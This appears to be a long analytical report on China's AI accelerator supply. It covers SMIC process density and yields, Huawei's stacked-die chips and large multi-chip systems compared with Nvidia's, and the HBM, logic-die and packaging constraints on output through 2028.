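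To space the lines more closely, the factory prints a row of temporary ridges, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the ridges. Two thin walls remain for every ridge, so the lines are half as far apart. Repeating the procedure on those walls gives four lines per ridge. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC also makes the fins of its transistors this way, reducing the pattern's spacing from 128 nanometres to 32. The factory then needs further exposures to cut the lines wherever the circuit has a gap.

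These extra steps take machine time, so a production line finishes fewer wafers a month. They also require more masks, the expensive plates that carry the pattern, and each new exposure has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. TSMC's N6 process needs only two lines per ridge in its lowest wiring layers. Despite the added difficulty, N+3 is only 5% denser than N6 by Ahmad and Wagner's measurements (113 million transistors per square millimetre against 108 million).

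Every extra step can also add flaws, which ruin a larger share of large dies than of small ones. If ten additional steps each add 0.005 fatal flaws per square centimetre, D rises by 0.05, and the number of working chips falls by about 7% for phone chips, 18% for 400-square-millimetre dies and 33% for 800-square-millimetre dies.

Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's next process, N+4, could reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's N5. But it would probably need the four-line method in one or two more wiring layers, take longer to develop than N+3 and leave less margin for error. If N+4 is 22% denser but also has more flaws, Huawei may at first get little more computing power from each wafer.

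### TechInsights' two analyses

TechInsights concluded in March 2026 that N+3 was not good enough for data-centre chips. Because DUV is limited and the process is new, yields would be low on dies much larger than a phone chip's, according to *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026). TechInsights thought China might keep developing the process out of national pride, without commercial success.

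TechInsights was more optimistic in *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026), which said that joining smaller dies with advanced packaging would give Chinese companies reasonable yields, large volumes and a commercially viable product. The two analyses are compatible if the first one concerned dies close to the reticle limit. In the worked example, an 800-square-millimetre die yields 12%, while two 400-square-millimetre dies provide the same area with a yield of 35% per die.

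Taken literally, however, the March conclusion applies to any AI die much larger than a phone chip. The 950's dies are 400 square millimetres, about three times the size of the Kirin 9020, and the 950PR was already in mass production on N+3 when TechInsights published. Mass production doesn't prove that a chip makes money, but Huawei later raised the prices of both versions of the 950, which suggests that it easily found buyers who would cover its costs.

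Commercial success also depends on what else those buyers can get. A yield of 35% might ruin a vendor that had to compete freely with Nvidia's best products, but a vendor can survive it much more easily in a country where customers cannot legally import those products.

### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's long-term answer to its lack of EUV machines is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two dies and bonds one on top of the other. The bond joins copper pads on the two dies directly, so the connections can be far denser than with solder. Signals can then take a short vertical path rather than a long wire across the die. The first product to use LogicFolding is a phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro (September 2026).

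According to a teardown described in Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the chip's top die is made on the N+3 process and holds most of the computing circuits, while the bottom die is made on N+2 and holds caches and connections. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. Major blocks such as the processor cores span both dies, with their caches on the bottom one.

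Shorter wires save energy. Huawei reports that the performance cores use 41% less power at equal performance. It also reports a 13% higher peak clock rate, but Epoch AI points out that the chip achieves either the power saving or the higher clock rate, depending on its voltage.

TechNode (2026) reports that Huawei's transistor density rose from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre, but Huawei counts the transistors on both dies and divides by the area of one. Each die therefore averages 119 million, 23% less than before, and the chip needs about 30% more silicon for the same number of transistors. Likely reasons are the lower die's older process and the vertical connections for power and signals, which take up about 8% of that die. LogicFolding can make a chip faster and more compact, but it does not make transistors cheaper.

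Stacking also multiplies yield losses unless the manufacturer can test the dies before bonding them. If each die works with probability Y and the factory bonds them untested, both work with probability Y². With the assumed 70% yield for phone chips, about half the stacks would work. The two dies of the Kirin 9050 Pro are a little smaller, at about 121 square millimetres each by the measurements in 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), so at the same flaw rate 73% of the dies and 53% of the stacks would work. The real figure could be higher, because cache memory usually has spare rows that can replace faulty ones, or lower, because bonding can also fail.

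凤凰网 also reports an X user's guess that the yield of finished packages is still low, based on the chip's use in only the Mate 90 Pro Max and more expensive models in that series. This is weak evidence, because phone makers often keep their best processor for their most expensive models. The brokerage Bernstein called the chip an underestimated breakthrough but said yield and heat remain problems for mass production.

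The bonding method determines whether Huawei can test dies before bonding them. Die-to-wafer bonding places individual dies, so the factory can pick ones that work. Wafer-to-wafer bonding joins two whole wafers before cutting them, so a good die may land on a bad one. techsoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* quotes B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University, as saying Huawei has prioritized wafer-to-wafer bonding. The 9050 Pro's two dies are the same size, which is consistent with this method because the dies on both wafers have to line up.

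Yang says this is because American, Dutch and Japanese export controls cover die-to-wafer machines, but Epoch AI lists those machines as uncontrolled. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei could still switch to the die-to-wafer method, which wastes less silicon, although it would have to place millions of dies one by one with great precision.

Testing dies before bonding them would greatly increase the number of working Ascend stacks. Two wafers of 400-square-millimetre dies make 143 stacks if the factory bonds the wafers whole. At D = 0.26, only 12% of these, or about 18, would work. If the factory tested the dies first, the same two wafers would give about 50 working stacks. With 800-square-millimetre dies, two wafers would give one working stack without testing and about eight with it. These figures leave out bonding failures.

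Epoch AI expects three more generations of folded phone chips before the first folded Ascend. Its planned date of 2030 may have changed, because Huawei has since brought forward the Ascend 960.

A few years of yield improvements would help a folded Ascend more than an ordinary one. If SMIC cut its flaw rate to 0.08 per square centimetre, the level implied by Huawei's 60% target, 54% of stacks made from two untested 400-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei plans a jump in the density of its phone chips in 2031, which Ahmad and Wagner think may require a third layer. Adding a third die of the same size would lower the yield to 40% at that flaw rate, and to about 4% at today's assumed rate of 0.26.

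## Using many weaker chips together

A system of 384 Huawei chips has more total speed and memory than Nvidia's 72-chip rack, but it draws almost four times as much power. Huawei's own measurements show that such a system can run a large model well for many users at once. There is much less evidence that it suits training the biggest models.

### Huang's argument

In the April 2026 podcast episode *Jensen Huang*, Dwarkesh Patel argued that China has about a tenth of America's computing power because its factories are stuck at 7 nanometres. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, answered that AI work runs in parallel and that China has plenty of electricity and empty data centres with power connected. "Why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together," he asked. If power is almost free, a buyer need not care how much work a chip does per watt. He added that 7-nanometre chips are "essentially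 Hopper", the generation of the H100, and that developers trained most of today's models on Hopper chips.

Huang's multiples are about right for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, since one B300 matches five Ascend 950s in 8-bit speed. They are too low for 4-bit work on the newer Rubin. His comparison with Hopper is also generous to the 950, because it takes two 950s to match one H100 in 8-bit speed.

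Dwarkesh Patel objected that memory bandwidth often limits both training and inference, and that China's older HBM might be almost ten times slower than the newest kind. Huang replied that "Huawei is a networking company" and could join its chips with optical links, much as Nvidia joins 72 GPUs in a rack. On paper, five or six 950DTs have as much memory bandwidth as one Rubin, a smaller gap than Patel suggested. But the links between the chips determine whether they can use that bandwidth on the same task.

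Huang was less convincing on total output. Asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, he said "millions", but IDC counted 812,000 for 2025. Dwarkesh Patel underestimated the 910C when he put it at a half to a third of the H200. It has 79% of the H200's 16-bit speed and two-thirds of its bandwidth. Huang said Chinese companies use twice as many chips, and that better algorithms can raise performance tenfold, far more than better chips do. Neither answer settles whether China can make enough chips.

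Nvidia had a commercial interest in the argument, because Huang wanted permission to sell in a market that the company had largely lost, and export controls look less useful if China can manage without American chips. But he also said that Chinese companies buy from Nvidia "because our chips are better". His interest is a good reason to check his claims, though they could still be right.

### Why twice the chips give less than twice the speed

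Some work divides almost perfectly across chips. If a model fits on one chip, an operator can serve twice as many users by putting a copy on a second chip, and the copies never need to communicate. But DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, needs at least six 910Cs just to hold its weights at one byte each, so the chips have to work together on each token.

One way to split a model across chips is to give each chip some of the rows of every table of weights. Each chip then computes part of the results, and the chips have to exchange these parts because the next table takes all of them as input. Another way is to give each chip a few of the model's layers. This requires less communication, but a chip may sit idle until the previous one has finished.

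Suppose several Ascend 950DTs share a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights. At two bytes per weight, the table takes up 34 megabytes, which one chip reads in 8.4 microseconds. Suppose also that each exchange between chips takes 3 microseconds, the round-trip delay Huawei gives for its Ascend 950 system (李, 2026, *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”*).

| Chips | Reading weights (µs) | Exchanging results (µs) | Total (µs) | Speed |
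|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 | 0 | 8.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 3 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Going from 8 chips to 16 increases the speed by only 15%, and no number of chips could make the calculation more than 2.8 times as fast. The results for one token take up only 8 kilobytes, so the delay matters far more here than the links' bandwidth. The loss is smaller with larger tables, and operators can also reduce it by processing many tokens at once or by computing one group of tokens while another waits for an exchange.

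In training, the amount of data the chips exchange also matters, because chips that work on different texts must combine their corrections to the weights after every step. *一文看懂昇腾超节点* (陈, 2026) reports that Huawei's simulations suggest communication could take more than 40% of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips. If communication takes 40% of the time and doubling the number of chips halves only the other 60%, each step takes 70% as long and the cluster is only 1.43 times as fast.

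Huawei's remedy is to enlarge the scale-up domain, the group of chips joined by a system's fastest links. In its simulations, a 100,000-chip cluster made of 4,000-chip groups has 2.75 times the utilisation of one made of 8-chip servers. 陈 says utilisation in large clusters is often under 30%. Raising 30% by a factor of 2.75 would give over 80%, which is implausibly high for training, so the simulated starting point was probably much lower. It makes sense that larger groups would raise utilisation, but the size of the gain comes from a model built by Huawei, which sells the systems.

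### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's first large system of this kind, the CloudMatrix 384 of 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910Cs. Twelve of its 16 racks hold 32 accelerators each, and the other four hold switches. The figures below compare the system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. They come from *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, an essay by Leon Liao defending Huang's argument.

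| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | *5.3* |
| 16-bit speed (thousand trillion operations/s) | 300 | 180 | *1.7* |
| HBM | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | *3.6* |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | *2.1* |
| Total bandwidth of the fast links | *134 TB/s* | *65 TB/s* | *2.1* |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | *3.9* |

Huawei's CloudMatrix needs 2.3 times as much power as Nvidia's racks for the same rated 16-bit speed. An operator could match its speed with 1.7 Nvidia racks drawing about 240 kilowatts. At the discounted Chinese price of 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the CloudMatrix's extra electricity costs around $155,000 a year, or about $400 per Huawei chip, which is a small expense for a buyer who can't get the Nvidia racks.

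The network's design sets the number of accelerators at 384. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, a paper by Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow, describes 48 servers with eight accelerators each. Every server has seven switch chips, and each of these connects to 16 larger switches in the communication racks. Each larger switch has 48 ports, one per server, and all of them are in use. To add more servers, Huawei would need switches with more ports or another layer of switches.

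Within that limit, the network is non-blocking, meaning all the chips can send data at full speed at the same time. According to the same paper, bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and communication takes less than a microsecond longer. However, each chip's connection is slower than an Nvidia GPU's, at about 0.4 terabytes a second in each direction compared with 0.9.

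Electrical signals fade quickly in copper, so a system spread over 16 racks needs optical links. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Dylan Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) count 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per accelerator. These devices turn electrical signals into light and back. They describe the design as entirely optical, but Epoch AI says it uses copper within racks. Nvidia announced a 256-GPU system with optical links in 2022 but never put it into production. Patel and colleagues attribute this to its cost, power use and unreliability. Huawei accepted the same drawbacks because its chips were weaker and its customers had more electricity to spare.

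### How well it runs a real model

The Huawei paper also reports tests with DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its expert layers contains 256 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them. The model therefore uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. The tests used 256 of the 384 accelerators, 96 to process prompts and 160 to generate answers. Those 160 accelerators have 320 dies, enough to put each of a layer's 256 experts on its own die and hold extra copies of the most heavily used ones.

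| Tokens per second per accelerator | Reading prompts | Writing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, Huawei's test | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| Nvidia H100, SGLang software | 6,288 | 2,172 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's public service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
| Nvidia H800, DeepSeek's performance test | 7,839 | 2,325 |

The 910C reached about 90% of the H100's speed at both stages, although its rated 8-bit speed is only 76% as high. That is much better than the 60% DeepSeek found in its comparison, perhaps because Huawei tuned its software for this one model. The engineers ran the Ascends themselves but took the Nvidia figures from other groups' publications, and the conditions differ slightly. None of the Nvidia results come from an NVL72, so the test provides little evidence about how CloudMatrix compares with Nvidia's large systems.

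The fast links helped. To use an expert on another die, the system has to send the token's numbers there and bring the result back. With 256 Huawei dies, sending took 152 microseconds and collecting the results took 149. On 256 H800s connected by an ordinary data-centre network, the same steps took 194 and 360 microseconds. But as Huawei's network grew from 8 to 256 dies, the bandwidth each die achieved when sending fell by 24%, from 71 to 54 gigabytes a second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* calls this a bottleneck to address in future work.

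Generating each user's answer faster greatly reduces an accelerator's total output. With a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, each accelerator served 96 requests at once and generated 1,943 tokens a second. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, it could serve only eight requests at once, and output fell to 538 tokens a second.

Huawei reported that over 750 CloudMatrix systems were in commercial use in July 2026 and over 1,000 in September, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A thousand full systems would contain 384,000 accelerators.

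### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

CloudMatrix's successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is supposed to join up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. Huawei planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026. It would fill 160 racks and take up about 1,000 square metres. Liao lists a total speed of 8 billion billion 8-bit operations a second and 1,152 terabytes of memory.

So far, Huawei appears to have delivered only a version an eighth of that size. The machine it first showed in public in July had 1,024 chips in 16 computing racks, and 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) gives 8,192 only as the maximum. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) also describes a 1,024-chip cluster, which Huawei's cloud business planned to start renting out in China on 30 September. Overseas customers got access on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud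 brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

The first cluster of 950DTs can't be a full SuperPoD either. ServerNews puts the cluster's cost at $150 million. Even if all of that went on chips, it would buy only 7,500 at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumed.

The 1,024-chip version performs 2 billion billion 4-bit operations a second. A single rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs would perform about 2.5 billion billion, if each GPU reaches the 35,000 trillion that Epoch AI expects.

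In the full SuperPoD, the speed of a link would depend on which chips it joins. Epoch AI describes three levels: 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips, and eight groups joined by a further layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, direct connections, but data for a distant chip has to pass through several switches and share the upper links with other traffic. Giving all 8,192 chips full speed at once would require too many switches and cables.

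Each chip can send 1 terabyte a second into this network, but how much reaches chips in other groups depends on the links between groups. The advertised total of 16,000 terabytes a second appears to be the sum of all the chips' connections in both directions. If chips chose their partners at random, seven-eighths of the data would have to go to another group. If the links between groups could carry a quarter of what the chips can send, each chip could then average only about 0.29 terabytes a second, less than in a CloudMatrix. Huawei has not published the capacity of those links, so outsiders can't work out the true figure.

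Nvidia's systems have a similar problem, but it occurs between racks. A Blackwell GPU can exchange 0.9 terabytes a second with any other GPU in its rack, but only 0.1 with GPUs outside it. Together, the rack's 72 GPUs are powerful enough that software can often keep the heaviest communication inside the rack.

Huawei may be settling on smaller systems than it first planned. Its earlier roadmap included an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips for late 2027, but the Atlas 960E it launched in September connects up to 4,096 (Huawei, 2026). The 960E uses 5,500 new optical units, placed close to the chips, instead of 48,000 conventional modules. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per accelerator, which suggests how much power optical links can use.

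### Are equal totals equally useful?

ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* responds to Huang by comparing two imaginary countries, each with computing power equal to 2 million H100s. "Nvidiana" has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest in a few large data centres. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million, of which only 50,000 are top chips, spread over several sites. ChinaTalk argues that only Nvidiana could train and serve the next generation of models, because Huaweiopolis's chips have worse number formats, memory bandwidth and links.

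The point about number formats was fair for the 910C, but the 950 has 4-bit circuits. The point about memory is mostly wrong when the two sets of chips have equal total computing power. Two million H100-equivalents would take about 800,000 B300s or almost 4 million 950DTs, and the 950DTs would have two and a half times as much total memory bandwidth. Even enough 910Cs to match that computing power would have about a quarter more total memory bandwidth than the B300s.

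ChinaTalk also says, correctly, that no network can supply data as fast as a chip's own memory, but chips that share a model don't need that speed from the network. In the example of the 34-megabyte table, each chip reads its weights from its own memory, and only 8 kilobytes of results cross the network. The delay of many exchanges slows the weaker chips down, as does the volume of corrections in training. ChinaTalk is therefore right that adding more chips brings smaller and smaller gains.

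Liao accepts that chips differ in quality but thinks ChinaTalk compares the wrong things. He argues that Huaweiopolis consists of many weak chips on ordinary networks, whereas Huawei designs the chips, links, memory and software as one system, and he cites CloudMatrix as the counterexample. He concedes that Huawei is behind in individual chips, energy efficiency and software, and that nobody has yet shown how reliably its largest systems can train a leading model.

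The DeepSeek-R1 measurements support Liao on inference. Training still has the same problem at a larger scale. One CloudMatrix system has about the rated speed of 300 H100s, but training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a developer would have to join a hundred or more systems through a slower network. Liao also does not adequately answer ChinaTalk's point that rival companies own China's chips and would be reluctant to pool them.

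### Suitable and unsuitable work

Large groups of weaker chips suit mixture-of-experts models with many users. The experts can be spread over many chips, and the operator can process enough requests together to keep the chips busy. The messages between chips are also small, so Epoch AI thinks slower links matter less than how quickly a chip can send and receive. DeepSeek seems to expect savings, as it said the price of its Pro model would fall sharply once Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume, according to 东方财富网's *华为业界最大规模超节点真机首次亮相* (2026).

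These systems are less suited to serving a few users who need very fast answers, as the 15-millisecond test shows. They also don't suit programs that constantly send large amounts of data between distant racks.

Training is the hardest case because thousands of chips must stay synchronised for weeks, and one failure can stop them all. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 GPUs, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days, according to *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026). That is almost eight times a day. With four times as many chips, each failing at the same rate, the run would stop about every 46 minutes. Faster links don't prevent such failures, and thousands of extra optical modules may cause more. Huawei says that CloudMatrix is the only Chinese system of its type to have trained a state-of-the-art model, but 李, who reports the claim, does not name the model or say how long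 the training took.

### Electricity

The evidence supports Huang's claim about power. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of chips, not electricity. According to them, the generating capacity it has added since 2011 equals that of the entire American grid. A CloudMatrix draws about 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator. If all 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 drew as much, they would need 2.2 gigawatts, or 19 terawatt-hours a year. Excluding cooling, that is about 0.2% of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China generates each year.

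Even with a national power surplus, some sites may lack enough power, and Huang's empty data centres may not be ready for use. Many of the newest systems need liquid cooling, which older buildings often lack. Huawei sells a smaller model, the Atlas 850E, that joins up to 96 chips and fits into standard air-cooled racks. Buildings without liquid cooling can therefore use Ascend chips, but in much smaller groups.

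China would run short of chips long before it ran short of electricity. It would need about 29 million 910Cs to match the computing power of Nvidia's worldwide output in 2026. They would use around 370 terawatt-hours a year, less than 4% of the country's electricity, but Huawei would have to make 19 times as many accelerators as Epoch AI expects it to produce this year.

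## What limits the number of Chinese chips

A shortage of HBM probably limits Huawei's accelerator output more than a shortage of processor dies does. Smaller Chinese vendors get less of SMIC's capacity, so dies may be harder for them to obtain than HBM.

### Three supplies that have to match

An Ascend 910C needs two working logic dies, eight stacks of HBM and time on a packaging line. If y is the share of packages that work, monthly output is

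y × min(dies / 2, stacks / 8, packaging capacity)

where "min" means the smallest of the three numbers. Suppose Huawei receives 200,000 working dies and 320,000 stacks in a month, and its packaging firms can assemble 60,000 accelerators. The dies are enough for 100,000 accelerators but the memory for only 40,000, of which 32,000 work at a packaging yield of 80%. A third of the packaging capacity stands idle, and 120,000 dies go into storage. Doubling the supply of dies would not add a single accelerator. Doubling the memory would raise output by only half, because packaging capacity would then run out.

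Patel and colleagues forecast a surplus of this kind for 2025. They expected SMIC to make enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 Ascends because it lacked the memory to finish the rest. They estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every die. That seems too high, because at the yields in the earlier worked example, 5 million would take about 74,000 wafers a month, more than SMIC's entire advanced capacity.

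### Logic dies

Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and more advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gives a much lower figure. Its sources said in February 2026 that China made fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers, presumably per month, and wanted to reach 100,000 in one to two years. One mentioned a target of another 500,000 by 2030.

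Idle machines probably do not explain the difference. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. But that figure includes older processes, and SMIC does not publish one for its advanced lines.

Whether SMIC has enough capacity depends on which estimate of Chinese chip production is right. In the worked example, a wafer gives about 20 finished 950s or between five and six finished 910Cs. At that rate, the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 11,000 wafers a month if SMIC made all the dies. Every 10 million phone processors would take another 2,600 wafers a month. If Huawei needed 40 million phone processors, it would use about 21,000 wafers a month in total. That is roughly a third of the capacity that Patel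 and colleagues estimate for SMIC, but more than Nikkei Asia estimates the whole country produces.

Huawei and other Chinese vendors compete for SMIC's 7nm wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. Nikkei Asia's sources say the central and local governments help allocate that capacity, with Huawei first, then Cambricon and T-Head. A small vendor could therefore run short of dies while Huawei has dies waiting for memory.

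Much of the 2025 output used dies from TSMC and memory from Korea, so it is weak evidence of SMIC's abilities. TSMC's 2.9 million dies could have supplied every Ascend that Patel and colleagues count for 2024 and 2025, even if a fifth of the packages failed. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. The 950PR is better evidence because it uses SMIC's own N+3 process.

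Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cited reports that factories they believe Huawei owns could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. That now looks unlikely, since in February Nikkei Asia described Huawei-linked chipmakers as still preparing for production.

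Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, should reach several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. At the yields in the worked example, 5,000 wafers a month would be enough for 1.2 million 950s a year, though a new production line would probably have lower yields at first.

Export controls have slowed this expansion less than they might have. The US government usually announces new controls in advance, and Japan and the Netherlands often follow months later or not at all. Patel and colleagues say Chinese companies use these delays to order years' worth of chipmaking machines.

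### Packaging

The interposers under the logic dies and HBM also come from wafers, though factories can make them with an older and easier process. If each accelerator needed a 2,400-square-millimetre interposer, a wafer would provide about 16. Making 1.5 million working accelerators a year would then take around 10,000 interposer wafers a month.

There is little public evidence on how much of this capacity China has. Bernstein thought packaging and foundry capacity were probably the main bottlenecks in 2025. In June 2026, TrendForce described access to advanced logic, HBM and packaging as "severely constrained". Epoch AI, like Patel and colleagues, thinks memory runs out first, but notes that its forecasts would be upper limits if logic or packaging ran out sooner.

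China can still buy many of the packaging machines it needs. Besi, a leading maker of equipment for bonding dies, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. But some of the growth in packaging will be for memory, because JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack HBM dies for the Chinese memory maker CXMT.

### Why HBM is hard to make

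An HBM stack contains eight or more memory dies. The manufacturer etches tiny holes through the silicon, fills them with copper, and grinds each wafer down to about a twentieth of a millimetre. It then lines up the dies and joins them with microscopic solder bumps.

As with stacked logic dies, one bad layer can ruin the whole stack, so the share of stacks that work is the product of the layers' success rates. If each layer has a 97% success rate, 78% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 69% of twelve-layer stacks do.

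CXMT's yield on HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, is only 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix, according to sources cited in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). If those figures refer to eight-layer stacks, each layer succeeds about 84% of the time at CXMT and 96% at SK Hynix. Closing that fairly small gap would nearly triple CXMT's output.

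CXMT is the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory that HBM builds on, with 10% of global revenue. But SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron earn practically all HBM revenue.

CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E by late August 2026, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, a trial run before the process is fully proven, and says mass production could follow in 2027. In October, Reuters' sources expected limited production to start within two months. One said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests and would cost more than foreign HBM3E.

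According to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November, and Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. Even less is known about XMC, a smaller Chinese memory maker, and Epoch AI assumes that it makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

China's requests to Washington also suggest that memory is the tightest constraint. During trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the US to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography machines, according to Patel and colleagues.

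### Where the memory for 2026 comes from

Epoch AI bases its estimate of 1.5 million Ascends on the combined memory from four sources. The figures in italics in the table are calculated, and they do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Source of memory | Accelerator | Units | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | *43%* |
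| Stockpile and past imports of HBM | 910C | 430,000 | *39%* |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | *14%* |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | *5%* |

The first figure comes from a report of Huawei's plans. The memory should be easier to get than HBM, because CXMT makes ordinary memory on a large scale. In September it announced mass production of a new generation of DRAM (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum*).

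The 910C figure depends on stockpiled HBM. Chinese companies imported about 13 million stacks before American controls took full effect at the end of 2024. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes per stack. It then subtracts the memory Huawei used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025:

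(300,000 × 64 + 610,000 × 128) / 0.8 ≈ 122 million gigabytes

The 45 million gigabytes left in the stockpile would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs, assuming 20% of the memory is lost in failed packages. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025, for a total of 430,000. It expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026.

The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks high. Each 950DT has four stacks, so Huawei would need 1.2 million stacks, including those lost in failed packages. That is hard to reconcile with Downing's report that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in late November, unless CXMT had been supplying Huawei with less advanced HBM without outsiders noticing.

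The figure for smuggled memory is the least certain. Epoch AI found unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's products, treated the excess as sales of smuggled HBM, and divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. Reuters' sources say HBM can cost several times more than usual through unofficial channels. If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would mean they sold only enough memory for about 27,000 chips.

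Epoch AI's total is consistent with a Wall Street Journal report, which Epoch cites, that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. IDC counted 572,000 in the first half, so this is plausible, but Huawei would have to ship over 60% more in the second half than in the first.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026. They thought CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and considered ordinary memory unsuitable for leading models. They were right about the HBM shortage, but Huawei got around part of it with the 950PR.

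Other Chinese vendors may also be using ordinary memory. Epoch AI's figures leave them 20% of the HBM stockpile, which would be enough for about 430,000 cards with 96 gigabytes each. IDC counts about 1.5 million of their cards in 2025 and the first half of 2026, so most of these probably don't use HBM, unless the vendors have found other supplies.

### Output to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI bases its forecast on the number of wafers CXMT sets aside for HBM.

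| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafers per month | Share going to Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | – |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% |

The wafer figures are estimates by Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to fall because of competition from Cambricon, Alibaba and others. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so chips finished in 2026 contain memory from wafers that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026. This delay and the gradual increase during the year together cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

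With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei's Chinese suppliers provide in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to nine times. Together, these ratios put Nvidia's total computing power at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, so Huawei's weaker chips offset much of its gain in memory supply. Measured in memory bandwidth, Huawei's output rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's to 3.2%.

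The 1% figure leaves out chips with ordinary memory, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's roadmap that the company would keep making them, but Huawei has since announced the 960PR, which has only a quarter of the 960DT's memory bandwidth. If the 960PR also uses ordinary memory, 750,000 of these chips would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents a year. They would also need more logic dies, so SMIC's capacity could become the main constraint.

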